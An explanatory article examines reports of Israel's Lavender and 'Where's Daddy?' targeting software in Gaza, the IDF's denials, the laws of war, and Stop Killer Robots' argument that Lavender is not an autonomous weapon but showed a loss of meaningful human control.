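# Stop Killer Robots on Israel's "Lavender" and "Where's Daddy?" targeting systems in Gaza

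## What were Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" reported to do?

Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" are two software tools that the Israeli military reportedly used to find people to attack in the Gaza Strip during the war that followed the Hamas-led assault on Israel on 7 October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham made both known in *‘Lavender’*, published on 3 April 2024. According to his sources, Lavender marked people as suspected members of armed groups, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted the army when one of them came home. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of that account.

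The report appeared in +972 Magazine, a nonprofit outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and in its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 2012 to seek a treaty on autonomous weapons, was among those who responded. It held that Lavender was not an autonomous weapon but showed the same loss of human control.

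### The sources

Abraham relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. He withheld their names and identified some by an initial. Four gave the figure of 37,000 marked people, two described how many civilians the army allowed a strike to kill, and one senior officer, identified as B., gave much of the account of daily work with Lavender. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage cannot serve as independent confirmation.

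A book and a lecture by senior officers give these reports some support that does not depend on the six sources. In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, published *The Human-Machine Team* under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. Human Rights Watch (2024) names him as Yossi Sariel. Sariel argues that people are a "bottleneck" in war because they cannot process enough information to produce the targets an army needs each day. He describes a "target machine" that could produce tens of thousands of targets while people still decided whether to attack.

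In a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, the head of the unit's data science and AI centre, "Col. Yoav", described a machine that used army data on known Hamas members to rate other Palestinians by their similarity to them. He said the army first used it in the fighting of May 2021 and that it helped identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. Human Rights Watch believes the machine was either Lavender or another tool with the same underlying technology.

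### From surveillance data to a list of names

The officers said the army needed such a tool because it had changed its policy. In earlier wars it applied the label "human target" only to senior commanders, whom its lawyers allowed it to kill at home even with civilians around. Before applying the label, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of the person's rank, find an address and contact details, and learn when the person was at home. That was manageable for a few dozen names. After 7 October the army extended the label to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank, so it had to find tens of thousands of people it had never routinely tracked.

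Lavender used data from the mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on the records of known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software extracted "features", the traits and habits that set known members apart, then searched for them in the general population. Sariel's book gives examples such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. But the book is a proposal rather than a description of Lavender, and Human Rights Watch cautions that nobody without access to the tool can fully know which data raise a person's score.

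The method, positive unlabelled learning, is better documented because the 2023 lecture described it. Developers ordinarily train a classifier on confirmed examples of both kinds, which here would be militants and civilians. With this technique, they have confirmed examples of only one kind, here militants. Everyone else enters the data unlabelled, as a mixture of civilians and undiscovered militants, and the algorithm searches that group for people who resemble the confirmed militants.

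This method would understandably suit an army that knows some of its enemies and wants to find the rest, but it leaves the army without a set of confirmed civilians for measuring how often the tool wrongly flags them. Human Rights Watch concludes that, over a large population, the process relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is a harsh verdict from an organisation that could not test the tool, but the underlying problem is real. The method measures resemblance to militants, and a person can resemble a militant without belonging to an armed group.

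Lavender's ratings also depended on who counted as a militant in its training data. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, such as civil defence workers. If so, the software would tend to give high ratings to anyone who used a phone the way public servants do. This is consistent with the officers' list of people Lavender typically flagged by mistake, which included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, residents who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

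The comparison gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100, which estimated how likely they were to be a militant. Officers had to choose a threshold, and anyone rated above it became a potential target. B. said that they were under constant pressure to supply more targets, and that on days without enough they attacked at a lower threshold. At its peak, he said, the system produced 37,000 potential targets, or about 1.6 per cent of the population. That figure is the number of people above the threshold at one moment, and it changed whenever officers moved the threshold, though people often repeat it as if it were a death toll.

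For roughly the first two weeks of the war, the army used these results only as an aid. It approved general use after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about nine in ten correct. From then on, according to the officers, staff only had to confirm that a junior target was a man, which took seconds, and did not have to look at the intelligence behind the name.

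Readers easily confuse Lavender with Habsora, or "the Gospel", which +972 and Local Call described in November 2023. Habsora proposes buildings and other structures as targets, whereas Lavender marks people. According to press accounts gathered by Human Rights Watch, Habsora's targets include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. A family home could therefore become a target either because Habsora proposed it or because Lavender marked someone who lived there. The IDF described a tool much like Habsora on its website in 2020 and mentioned Habsora by name there in 2023, so its existence is not in dispute.

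### "Where's Daddy?" and the family home

The officers said that the army systematically chose to attack marked people in their homes, largely because surveillance systems could automatically link nearly everyone in Gaza to a house. Several programs, including "Where's Daddy?", tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them went home. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

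Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could confirm no other technical detail. Press reports say the tool tracks people by the location of their mobile phones. That location may be inexact, especially when it comes from the cell towers within a phone's reach, and the war had damaged Gaza's network and cut off the electricity people needed to charge their phones. Even when the location is exact, someone other than the target may be carrying the phone, because people in wartime swap phones, lose them, and give them to relatives. B. said that most of the mistakes he knew of happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man.

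At first the army entered several thousand people into the tracking programs, including all of Hamas's elite Nukhba unit, its anti-tank fighters, and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One officer told Abraham that within weeks "it was everyone" whom Lavender had marked. Officers copied names from the lists in bulk. One recalled adding about 1,200 on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. In retrospect, he thought this had been a serious decision to take at his level.

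After the alert, the military chose a bomb, calculated how many civilians the strike would probably kill, and carried out the strike. Sometimes the bomb hit the house after the target had left, because nobody had checked again in real time.

### The military's reply

The IDF responded in a statement to the Guardian, which it also published on its website. It said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or one that tries to predict who might be a terrorist. According to the statement, analysts identify the targets, and information systems only help them. The IDF described the supposed system as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" to keep information on members of armed groups up to date, and said it was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its directives require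 analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions.

In the rest of its statement, about the strikes, the IDF said that Hamas places its fighters and military assets among civilians as a method of operation and uses the population as a human shield. It said that its procedures require an assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that it does not strike when that harm would be excessive. It also said that it chooses munitions to suit the target and its surroundings, and that the clear majority of those it uses are precision-guided. According to the IDF, unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, and pilots release them at a point that onboard systems calculate for precision. The IDF said that it investigates exceptional incidents, and it rejected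 outright the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The IDF spokesperson gave +972 a similar but shorter answer, calling the software "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination". "Incrimination" is the army's term for establishing that someone is a militant.

Two and a half years later, a documentary revived the dispute. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers and all anonymous. Some of the testimony had already appeared in the directors' earlier reporting, so the film is not entirely separate evidence. The IDF replied that nobody could verify who the speakers were or whether they had served at all, and that only human personnel select targets and approve strikes. It issued a longer rebuttal on 1 October, which *Nearly month after controversy, IDF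 hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) sets out point by point. The IDF now referred to Lavender by name, describing it as "a database that assists intelligence analysts", and said AI had "never independently selected targets to strike".

The wording had shifted since 2024, when the IDF denied having any AI system that identifies militants. The sentence about independent selection is a narrower denial, because it would still be true if software rated people and analysts then approved the names. The change may only mean that a different person drafted the statement.

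### Where the accounts meet

In both accounts, the army has software that combines intelligence about suspected members of armed groups, and a person gives the order to strike. The officers do not dispute that a member of Hamas's military wing is a lawful target, and one of them, A., said so. They also partly agreed that Hamas operates from among civilians, but said the army routinely bombed marked men in houses where there was no military activity.

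It is disputed whether the software predicts who is a militant, and the evidence against the 2024 denial does not come only from anonymous officers. A serving head of data science in Unit 8200 had told a university audience about machine learning "for finding new terrorists", as quoted by Human Rights Watch. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless, for example, the army had stopped using that system by 2024. The statement to the Guardian did not deny tracking people to their homes, and Human Rights Watch confirmed that a tool of this kind exists.

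Other claims rest only on the officers' word: the figure of 37,000, the general approval after two weeks, the lowering of the threshold to meet demand, the bulk copying of names into the tracker, and the near absence of any check on junior targets. The IDF cites its directives in response, but both accounts could be true, since the officers were describing what they did rather than what the directives required. The IDF has also objected, as Ben Kimon reported, that the interviewees in the film had usually seen only the early, intelligence stage of a longer process. That is a fair caution about how commanders approved strikes, but it has less force against testimony about Lavender, because marking people is the intelligence stage. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, concedes that no outsider can fully assess the reported claims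 unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

### The rules of war

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies here whether or not software is a weapon. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, as the IDF noted in its statement, and so is a person who takes a direct part in hostilities. Working for a Hamas-run government does not by itself make someone a lawful target. "Terrorist" is not a category in this law, and Human Rights Watch objects to software that classifies people that way.

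A lawful target may still be unlawful to attack at a given moment. Under the rule of proportionality, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Whether commanders complied depends on the information they had before the strike, not on its outcome. The rule of precautions requires them to take all feasible steps to keep civilian harm low, including checking that the target is what they think it is. The law does not forbid attacking an enemy commander at home, but the attacker must consider the family's presence when judging proportionality, and the duty to take precautions still applies.

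The laws of war also presume that a person is a civilian, so an attacker who is in doubt about someone's status must treat that person as one. This rule is especially relevant to a tool like Lavender, as the officers described it, because any rating short of certainty leaves doubt about a person's status, and the threshold sets how much doubt the army will accept. An officer who lowers the threshold because the day's targets have run out has no new information about the people who now fall above it.

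## Why did the campaign say that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon?

Stop Killer Robots said in *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza*, a short statement from April 2024, that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon because it recommends targets while a person decides on and carries out each strike. Unlike international humanitarian law, the treaty that the campaign wants would cover only autonomous weapons. In the same statement, the campaign argued that the use of Lavender showed a loss of human control.

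### The April 2024 statement

The statement is undated. Abraham's report came out on Wednesday 3 April, and the campaign responded "immediately upon its publication", according to World Politics Review's *The Real ‘Killer Robots’ Are Already Here—and They’re Us*. Mines Action Canada, a co-founder of the campaign, mentioned the statement in an article written the following week, so the campaign must have published it by about 14 April. Reaching Critical Will's disarmament newsletter, *April 2024 E-News* (2024), also reported it that month.

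The campaign called Lavender a "data processing system" and said that the decision to strike was "made and carried out separately by a human and not a machine". It stated this as fact, although it attributed much else about Lavender to reports. It had good grounds, since the officers and the IDF agree that people ordered the strikes. The campaign also quoted a passage from +972 in which a person with a high rating "automatically becomes a potential target for assassination", but the automatic step there is the listing of a name, and an attack still needed an order.

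The campaign's first complaint was digital dehumanisation, its term for reducing people to data that is then used to make decisions that harm them. It objected to rating the general population of Gaza on behaviour such as communication patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. This objection would apply even if Lavender were more accurate and officers were more careful, because the software would still rate everyone. It is less clear how Lavender differs from older methods, since officers who built target files by hand also worked from data about a person. The difference is probably scale, because those officers started from a suspect, whereas Lavender started from nearly everyone. Mines Action Canada added that turning people into data makes it "much easier to kill them". Human Rights Watch said only that it may have this effect.

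In its statement, the campaign named automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but did not explain it. It explained the term in its *Frequently asked questions* (FAQ), warning that people may trust recommendations without understanding how the software produced them, and that the desire for speed can limit how much they think about a decision. The campaign also feared an accountability "smoke screen", in which nobody can tell who is responsible when a recommendation leads to a violation of the law.

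The campaign based its claim about the loss of meaningful human control on +972's report that officers had "sweeping approval" to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to check why the software had chosen a name or look at the raw intelligence. This claim depends more than any other in the statement on the testimony of the officers who spoke to Abraham, which the IDF contradicts.

The campaign noted that an attacker must treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian, and it said that the ratings raised "grave concerns" about compliance, but it did not say that Israel had broken the law. It also said that the behavioural profiles had an "error margin of 10%", which uses the figure loosely. The figure comes from the army's reported hand check of a sample of names. It does not measure how well the software rated the whole population, and it may not have held after officers lowered the threshold.

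The statement ended with a call for "clear prohibitions and regulations on autonomy in weapons systems". The campaign noted that over 100 countries, the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for a legal instrument, and said that the growing use of systems with "concerning levels of autonomy" made one urgent. This is the weakest step in its argument, because the campaign had just explained that Lavender leaves the decision to people, so the proposed rules would not apply to it. Lavender supports the call only by analogy, as an early example of harms that autonomous weapons would make worse.

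The campaign had already said that Habsora, the tool that proposes buildings as targets, was "not an autonomous weapon", but raised concerns about digital dehumanisation, automation bias and human control. It did so in *Use of automated targeting system in Gaza*, an earlier statement that is also undated. Much of the wording is the same as in the Lavender statement, including the call for a legal instrument. The campaign was more tentative about control in the earlier statement, warning that people "may become over reliant" on recommendations, whereas by April it wrote of a "lack of meaningful human control" in the decisions to attack. The earlier statement also fitted its subject less well, because the campaign worried about software that reduces people to traits such as ethnicity, weight or gait, while press accounts describe Habsora as a tool for choosing structures.

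The campaign was similarly careful in *Use of robots for military purposes in Gaza*, about remote-controlled robot "dogs" that Israel reportedly used for surveillance. It noted that the robots did not appear to carry weapons, and again presented them as a warning that new law was needed.

### The definition

The campaign's 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* defines an autonomous weapon system as one that detects a target and applies force to it by processing data from sensors. Under this definition, a person activates the system, which can then apply force for a period without direct human approval. Sensor processing, rather than a person, determines the specific object of the attack and its exact time and place.

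Under the campaign's definition, the system must be a weapon, its sensor processing must trigger the use of force, and it must be able to attack without a person approving that attack. The campaign treats autonomy as a way a weapon functions, so the same weapon could be autonomous in one mode and not in another. The definition does not mention AI. A simple device that fires when a heat sensor's reading passes a preset level could meet it, but software that only produces lists would not, however advanced it was.

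The definition also does not mention meaningful human control, so the campaign could say both things about Lavender without contradicting itself. The campaign uses meaningful human control as a separate standard for deciding what a treaty should do with autonomous weapons. Under this standard, a person must be able to judge the effects of an attack morally and legally, and must answer for them. To do that, the user needs to understand how the system works and the setting it will operate in. The system must be predictable and reliable, and the user must be able to limit where and for how long it functions.

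The campaign would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control, along with all those that target people, and would regulate the rest. It uses "killer robots" only for the weapons it would ban. Under this policy, people can have meaningful control over some autonomous weapons. They can also lack it in an attack with an ordinary bomb, for example when the officer who approves the target does not know why the name is on the list.

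### Three cases

As the officers described it, Lavender rates people and marks names, an officer approves a name, a tracking program reports that the person is home, and the military decides to bomb the house. Lavender falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because it is not a weapon and applies no force. In its FAQ, Stop Killer Robots says that target recommendation systems would therefore not come under a treaty on autonomous weapons. Mines Action Canada compared Lavender to an intelligence officer rather than to a weapon's guidance system, and pointed out that the weapons used were conventional.

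Lavender, the tracker and the aircraft could also be treated as one weapon system. That system does apply force, so whether it counts as autonomous would depend on the human order to strike. The tracker's alert relies on phone data, which is close to a sensor input, but the alert goes to an officer and does not release a bomb. The campaign's definition requires only that "direct human approval" be absent, and sets no minimum for how carefully a person must think before giving it. Even a careless approval would therefore keep the combined system outside the definition, though it could still fail the standard of meaningful human control.

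A weapon with automatic target recognition is closer to being autonomous. For example, a drone's camera and software might pick out tanks and propose them to an operator, who must approve every attack. Only that approval keeps the drone from being autonomous, because it is a weapon and its own sensors detect the targets. The campaign calls such weapons "approval based systems". It also doesn't consider fire control systems autonomous, such as SmartShooter's SMASH, which can lock a rifle onto a target that the operator has chosen and fire at the operator's command. The campaign admits that outsiders have difficulty verifying which functions of a weapon run without a person. This is a serious limitation, because an army might remove the approval step without any visible change.

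An armed drone would be an autonomous weapon system if an army loaded Lavender's list into it, launched it over a neighbourhood and let it fire whenever its sensors matched a face or a phone signal to an entry. A person would have activated the drone, but the sensor match would trigger each strike without anyone approving it.

The army might answer that an officer had approved the list. Stop Killer Robots rejects this kind of reply because it considers a weapon autonomous if it engages targets without a direct command, even if people have set some parameters in advance. The reply is strongest if the officer had examined every name, since a person would then have chosen whom to attack. But the sensors would still determine when and where the attack happened, and also who died if the man on the list had given his phone to his son. The campaign would want the drone banned however good the list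 was, because the drone would target people.

Lavender could send the same list to an officer or a drone, but the classification changes with the drone because there is no person between the list and the strike. When the campaign wrote its FAQ, it said there were no verified reports of anyone using a weapon that worked without that person.

### Why the campaign kept the distinction

In the FAQ, the campaign says that distinguishing autonomous weapons from other systems allows it to "lobby effectively for new international law" while still pointing to the concerns they share. It does not elaborate, but its 2024 submission suggests that a broader definition would have put progress toward a treaty at risk. More than 115 states supported a binding instrument by then. The campaign also wrote that states had reached a broad understanding of what autonomous weapons are through their work in the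 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty forum in Geneva. Stretching the term to include Lavender would probably have reopened the debate over the definition. It would also have given opponents an easy answer, since Israel could say that people order its strikes.

In the submission, Stop Killer Robots cited its own Lavender statement and described the tools in Gaza as "decision-support systems". It said they were not autonomous weapons, but showed how the pursuit of speed and the erosion of human control could contribute to devastating harm to civilians. According to Mines Action Canada, campaigners had warned since the beginning of the CCW talks about systems that leave a person only seconds to confirm a target.

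The distinction is also accurate, whatever its tactical value. Human Rights Watch repeated it in almost the same words in September 2024, but it co-founded the campaign, so its view is not independent. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) also separates decision-support systems from autonomous weapons. It says that decision-support systems raise some distinct issues, which talks on autonomous weapons have neglected or left out.

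### What the statement did not contain

Neither the campaign's April 2024 statement nor the FAQ mentions "Where's Daddy?", though the FAQ gives Habsora, Lavender and the American Project Maven as examples. Mines Action Canada and Human Rights Watch both discussed the tool in 2024, but in their own publications. In June 2026 the campaign signed a text that names it, *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, which the Association for Progressive Communications published on 17 June. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* lists the campaign among the signatories. In the text published by Amnesty International USA, the groups argue that Israel's use of systems such as Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy" may help to hide international crimes behind an appearance of objectivity.

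The April statement also mentions neither a 2026 deadline for a treaty nor a General Assembly resolution, though both predated it. In October 2023 the heads of the UN and of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly called for a treaty by 2026, and the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons later that year. The campaign endorsed the deadline in its 2024 submission responding to that resolution, and its FAQ mentions both the deadline and the resolution. The April statement also does not ask Israel to stop using Lavender or propose a rule for software of that kind.

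### Lavender as a "killer robot"

Other advocates have often not made this distinction. *Killer robots*, a CIVICUS Lens article that supports the campaign's demands, defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. It then cites Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" as evidence that the impact of such weapons is "already apparent", although none of the three meets that definition. In *Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the advocacy group Masaar lists Lavender as an example of the harm these weapons cause. It also describes "Where's Daddy?" as carrying out bombings, although Abraham's sources said it alerted an officer.

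Some coverage avoided the mistake of treating Lavender as an autonomous weapon. On 4 April 2024 Fortune contrasted Lavender with "Terminator-style autonomous weapons", and a headline in World Politics Review blamed people. The campaign itself makes the confusion more likely, because it is named Stop Killer Robots and responded to Lavender by calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A reader could reasonably assume that the treaty would ban Lavender.

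Calling Lavender an autonomous weapon also draws attention away from the people who made the decisions. Mines Action Canada criticized the "techno-confusion" around Lavender and said that civilians were dying because of human choices. Military personnel chose when to attack the people on the list, which weapons to use, and how many civilians they were prepared to kill.

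## Did people still control the decision to attack?

People ordered the strikes, but according to testimony about low-ranking targets early in the war, their approvals fell well short of meaningful human control. Review was more careful in other units and for other targets, so the campaign's claim holds for only part of the bombing. A separate dispute is whether the software or the army's own rules caused more of the harm.

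### How officers reviewed a name

B., the senior officer who described working with Lavender, told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from the voice. If Lavender marked a woman, the army assumed it had probably made a mistake, because no women serve in the military wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". One source also called the staff a "rubber stamp".

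This check could catch only one kind of error. A policeman or a boy whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass it, and one officer said that the software marked some minors. The 20 seconds covered only who the target was. The army still had to consider the expected harm to civilians before it bombed the house.

Two American newspapers found more variation in December 2024. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that checks differed from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that this was not its policy and that superiors would have overruled an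 analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

According to The Washington Post, analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or Habsora. Two people told the paper that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male.

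These accounts make it harder to dismiss B. as an exception, although most of the witnesses are anonymous and some may have spoken to more than one outlet. They also show that the 20 seconds he described was not the standard everywhere.

Abraham's sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. They said the general approval to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. But one of them, E., said the mass bombing took place only in the first week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, officers had little time to carry it out under that approval. Kingsley's reporting suggests the bombing lasted longer, because the military leadership was still issuing rules for strikes on low-ranking militants in November.

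### What the 10 per cent figure measured

The often-quoted 10 per cent error rate comes from the hand check that preceded the general approval. Staff checked several hundred sampled names and judged nine in ten to be correct. The rate is therefore the share of marked people whom the software got wrong. It does not measure the share of Gaza's civilians whom Lavender marked, or how many militants the software missed.

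The staff's definition of a correct result matters more than the size of the sample. Even a sample of 300 names would have a margin of sampling error of only three to four percentage points either way. But if the staff defined "Hamas operative" as loosely as the team that trained Lavender reportedly did, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. They also had only the army's own intelligence to check against, and six officers told Kingsley that its databases sometimes held outdated information. The check did not measure whether the marked man still had his phone, whether he was at home when the bomb fell, or who died with him.

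At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names on Lavender's list at its reported peak would take about 206 hours, or a little over ten hours each for twenty officers. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the list would include 3,700 people who were not militants. These rough calculations illustrate the scale and do not describe what the army did.

The calculation assumes that every name received one review of the same length and that the sample's error rate held for the whole list. The 3,700 are people wrongly listed, not people killed, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. The figure also leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on men Lavender had correctly identified. The 3,700 people make up only about 0.16 per cent of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Because civilians far outnumber militants, a tool can leave almost every civilian off its list and still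 be wrong about one name in ten.

The true error rate may have been higher when the list was longest, because the list grew when officers lowered the threshold, and people with lower ratings are more likely to be civilians if the ratings are at all accurate. Suppose the staff drew their sample from a list of 20,000 names with 2,000 errors, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 names, a fifth of them wrong. The longer list would contain 5,400 errors, or nearly 15 per cent. These numbers are invented to show why an error rate measured at one threshold does not apply at another.

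The army also probably had time for a better check. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. Three minutes on each of the 37,000 names would take 1,850 hours, or about six hours per soldier. An hour on each name would take about ten twelve-hour shifts per soldier. The soldiers had other work and the list kept changing, so the checks would have taken longer in practice, but a longer review still seems to have been possible if the army had accepted a slower pace of bombing. One of Abraham's sources defended the short checks, saying that verification was worth an officer's time for a senior commander but not for a junior militant.

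### How many civilians officers could risk

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. B. said the number later fell to five and then rose again. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders, and one source said it accepted about 300 for the strike that killed Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. By comparison, an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State said he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the usual allowance for a low-level commander was zero.

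The evidence for these allowances is stronger than the evidence about review times, because Kingsley reported on the military orders themselves and confirmed them with officers who knew their content. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier conflicts with Hamas the limit was sometimes five and rarely ten or more. A second order, on 8 October, let strikes endanger no more than 500 civilians a day in total, but the leadership dropped that limit two days later. From 5 November officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. The IDF acknowledged its rules had changed after the Hamas attack and said its forces had continued to follow the law.

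Officers could still judge each strike separately under a ceiling of 20, so the ceiling alone does not prove that they ignored proportionality. A., who worked in a target operations room, said that officers did not make these separate judgments and that "the principle of proportionality did not exist". The IDF says that its procedures require an individual assessment of every strike. The orders confirm the ceiling, but the only evidence of how officers acted within it is testimony.

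Officers also had to estimate how many people were in the house. +972 Magazine reported that software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If that share was half, a house with ten residents was counted as having five, and nobody watched the building to check.

Kingsley described how badly such an estimate could fail. On 16 November 2023 the military hit a house in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City, while trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war. Two surviving brothers said 52 people were sheltering there that day and at least 42 died. Most of the neighbourhood's residents had left, so the formula would have suggested that only a handful of people remained.

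### The practice against the campaign's standard

Stop Killer Robots did not define meaningful human control in its April 2024 statement, but its broader policy on autonomous weapons requires a person to understand the system and its setting, judge the effects of an attack, and be accountable for them. The reported treatment of junior targets fell well short of each requirement.

The officers did not have to know why Lavender had marked someone. Responsible Statecraft argues that officers who approve such targets cannot even inspect the reasons for a recommendation. The Post's account suggests that this was partly due to how the military used the system, since an analyst could open the information that led to a prediction. But former officials said that senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person. This weakens the IDF's assurance that a commander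 makes the final decision, because a commander who does not know where a name came from has little reason to question it.

Officers' information about the situation could be hours old. One source recalled that a target was home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed his building at 3 a.m. By then he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were inside.

To foresee the effects of a strike, people need some way to learn whether earlier forecasts were right. Abraham's sources said that, to save time, the army stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior targets marked by Lavender. They did not know how many civilians had died, or even whether the target had died. On accountability, Kingsley reported in December 2024 that nobody had faced charges over the air campaign. The army was known to have dismissed only two officers, after a drone strike that killed foreign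 aid workers.

The campaign was therefore right about units that worked as B. described. But its April 2024 statement was too broad, because it treated decisions on Lavender's targets in general as lacking human control. An analyst who spent hours on a name and listened to the man's calls may well have understood why he was a target, although the crude estimates of who was in the house would still have made the effects of an attack hard to foresee.

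### Automation bias, or an order?

The campaign attributed part of the problem to automation bias. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) explains that people trust digital tools too much partly because they see them as more neutral than humans. Citing unnamed studies, including some of military uses, it reports that people scrutinise automated outputs less and may keep relying on them when other information contradicts them. It adds that people rely on such tools more when they must produce many targets quickly, a danger the International Committee of the Red Cross has also identified. This research makes automation bias a plausible explanation, but it cannot show how often the bias affected officers using Lavender.

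B.'s account partly fits the pattern. He said staff checked more carefully at first and stopped because the software kept "getting it right". He also trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is understandable, since grief can distort judgement. But angry or frightened people could still lower the threshold or raise the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill, and the software would not correct for that.

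Automation bias means trusting a result too readily when one is free to question it, and much of the testimony does not fit that description. Abraham's sources said that the army essentially told them to treat Lavender's result as an order. They also knew about the 10 per cent error rate and went ahead, so they were accepting the software's mistakes more than overestimating its accuracy. Better training might help a biased analyst, but it would do little for one whose superiors had told him to skip the check.

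RUSI suggests that the hurried reviews probably came from a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve targets, and fatigue. This seems more likely than automation bias alone. Automation bias may have mattered most among the commanders who took one successful sample as grounds for removing the checks.

### Did software or policy drive the harm?

The IDF (2024) gives its fullest defence in an article last updated on 19 October 2026. It says that after the analyst's check, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target and an operational commander must decide whether to strike. It also says that a person's presence in Lavender is never sufficient grounds for targeting them. The IDF told the Post that its tools had reduced civilian harm by making the process more accurate. Some units waited to hear a man discuss his role in Hamas, and some reviews took hours, which supports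 the IDF's account. If these practices were typical, B. was describing a breach of the rules, but the IDF's article does not show how often officers followed those rules.

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless*, doubts that careful review was possible at the pace the IDF announced. The air force reported hitting 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on targeting duty at any time, which would have given each about 17 minutes per target. A former military lawyer commented under the article that not every target file needs a lawyer's review, and that trained commanders can make many of these judgements. That is a reasonable point about lawyers, but somebody still had to examine the targets. The haste did not begin with Lavender, because these strikes came before the general approval of its lists, and many of the targets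 came from a bank that the army had vetted before the war.

This supports those who emphasize human choices. In *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, Goodfriend (2024) argues that commanders loosened the criteria for killing people at home and accepted more civilian deaths in each strike. Brian Merchant, a technology reporter, told +972 Magazine that AI gives militaries a rationale for violence they already wanted to commit. The title of Charli Carpenter's article in World Politics Review calls people the real killer robots.

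The order of events is the strongest evidence for their view. On the first afternoon of the war, the leadership allowed officers to risk 20 civilians per strike, about two weeks before it reportedly approved the general use of Lavender's lists.

Kingsley also describes two attacks on the same man, Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad. In 2014 the military telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile before destroying his home, and everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023 the military bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. According to his brother, the strike killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family. The military had known who he was for years and did not need Lavender to find him, but by 2023 it would accept more harm to kill him.

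Others argue that speed and scale removed human judgement whatever the rules were. Responsible Statecraft says people cannot verify enough targets to carry out 1,000 strikes a day. A former Israeli chief of staff said that analysts produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Habsora software, which produced 100 a day. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes between software's effect on how people respond to a recommendation and its effect on how many lawful targets an army can find. Even a perfectly accurate Lavender could have increased civilian deaths, because it would have given the army thousands more men to bomb at home with their families.

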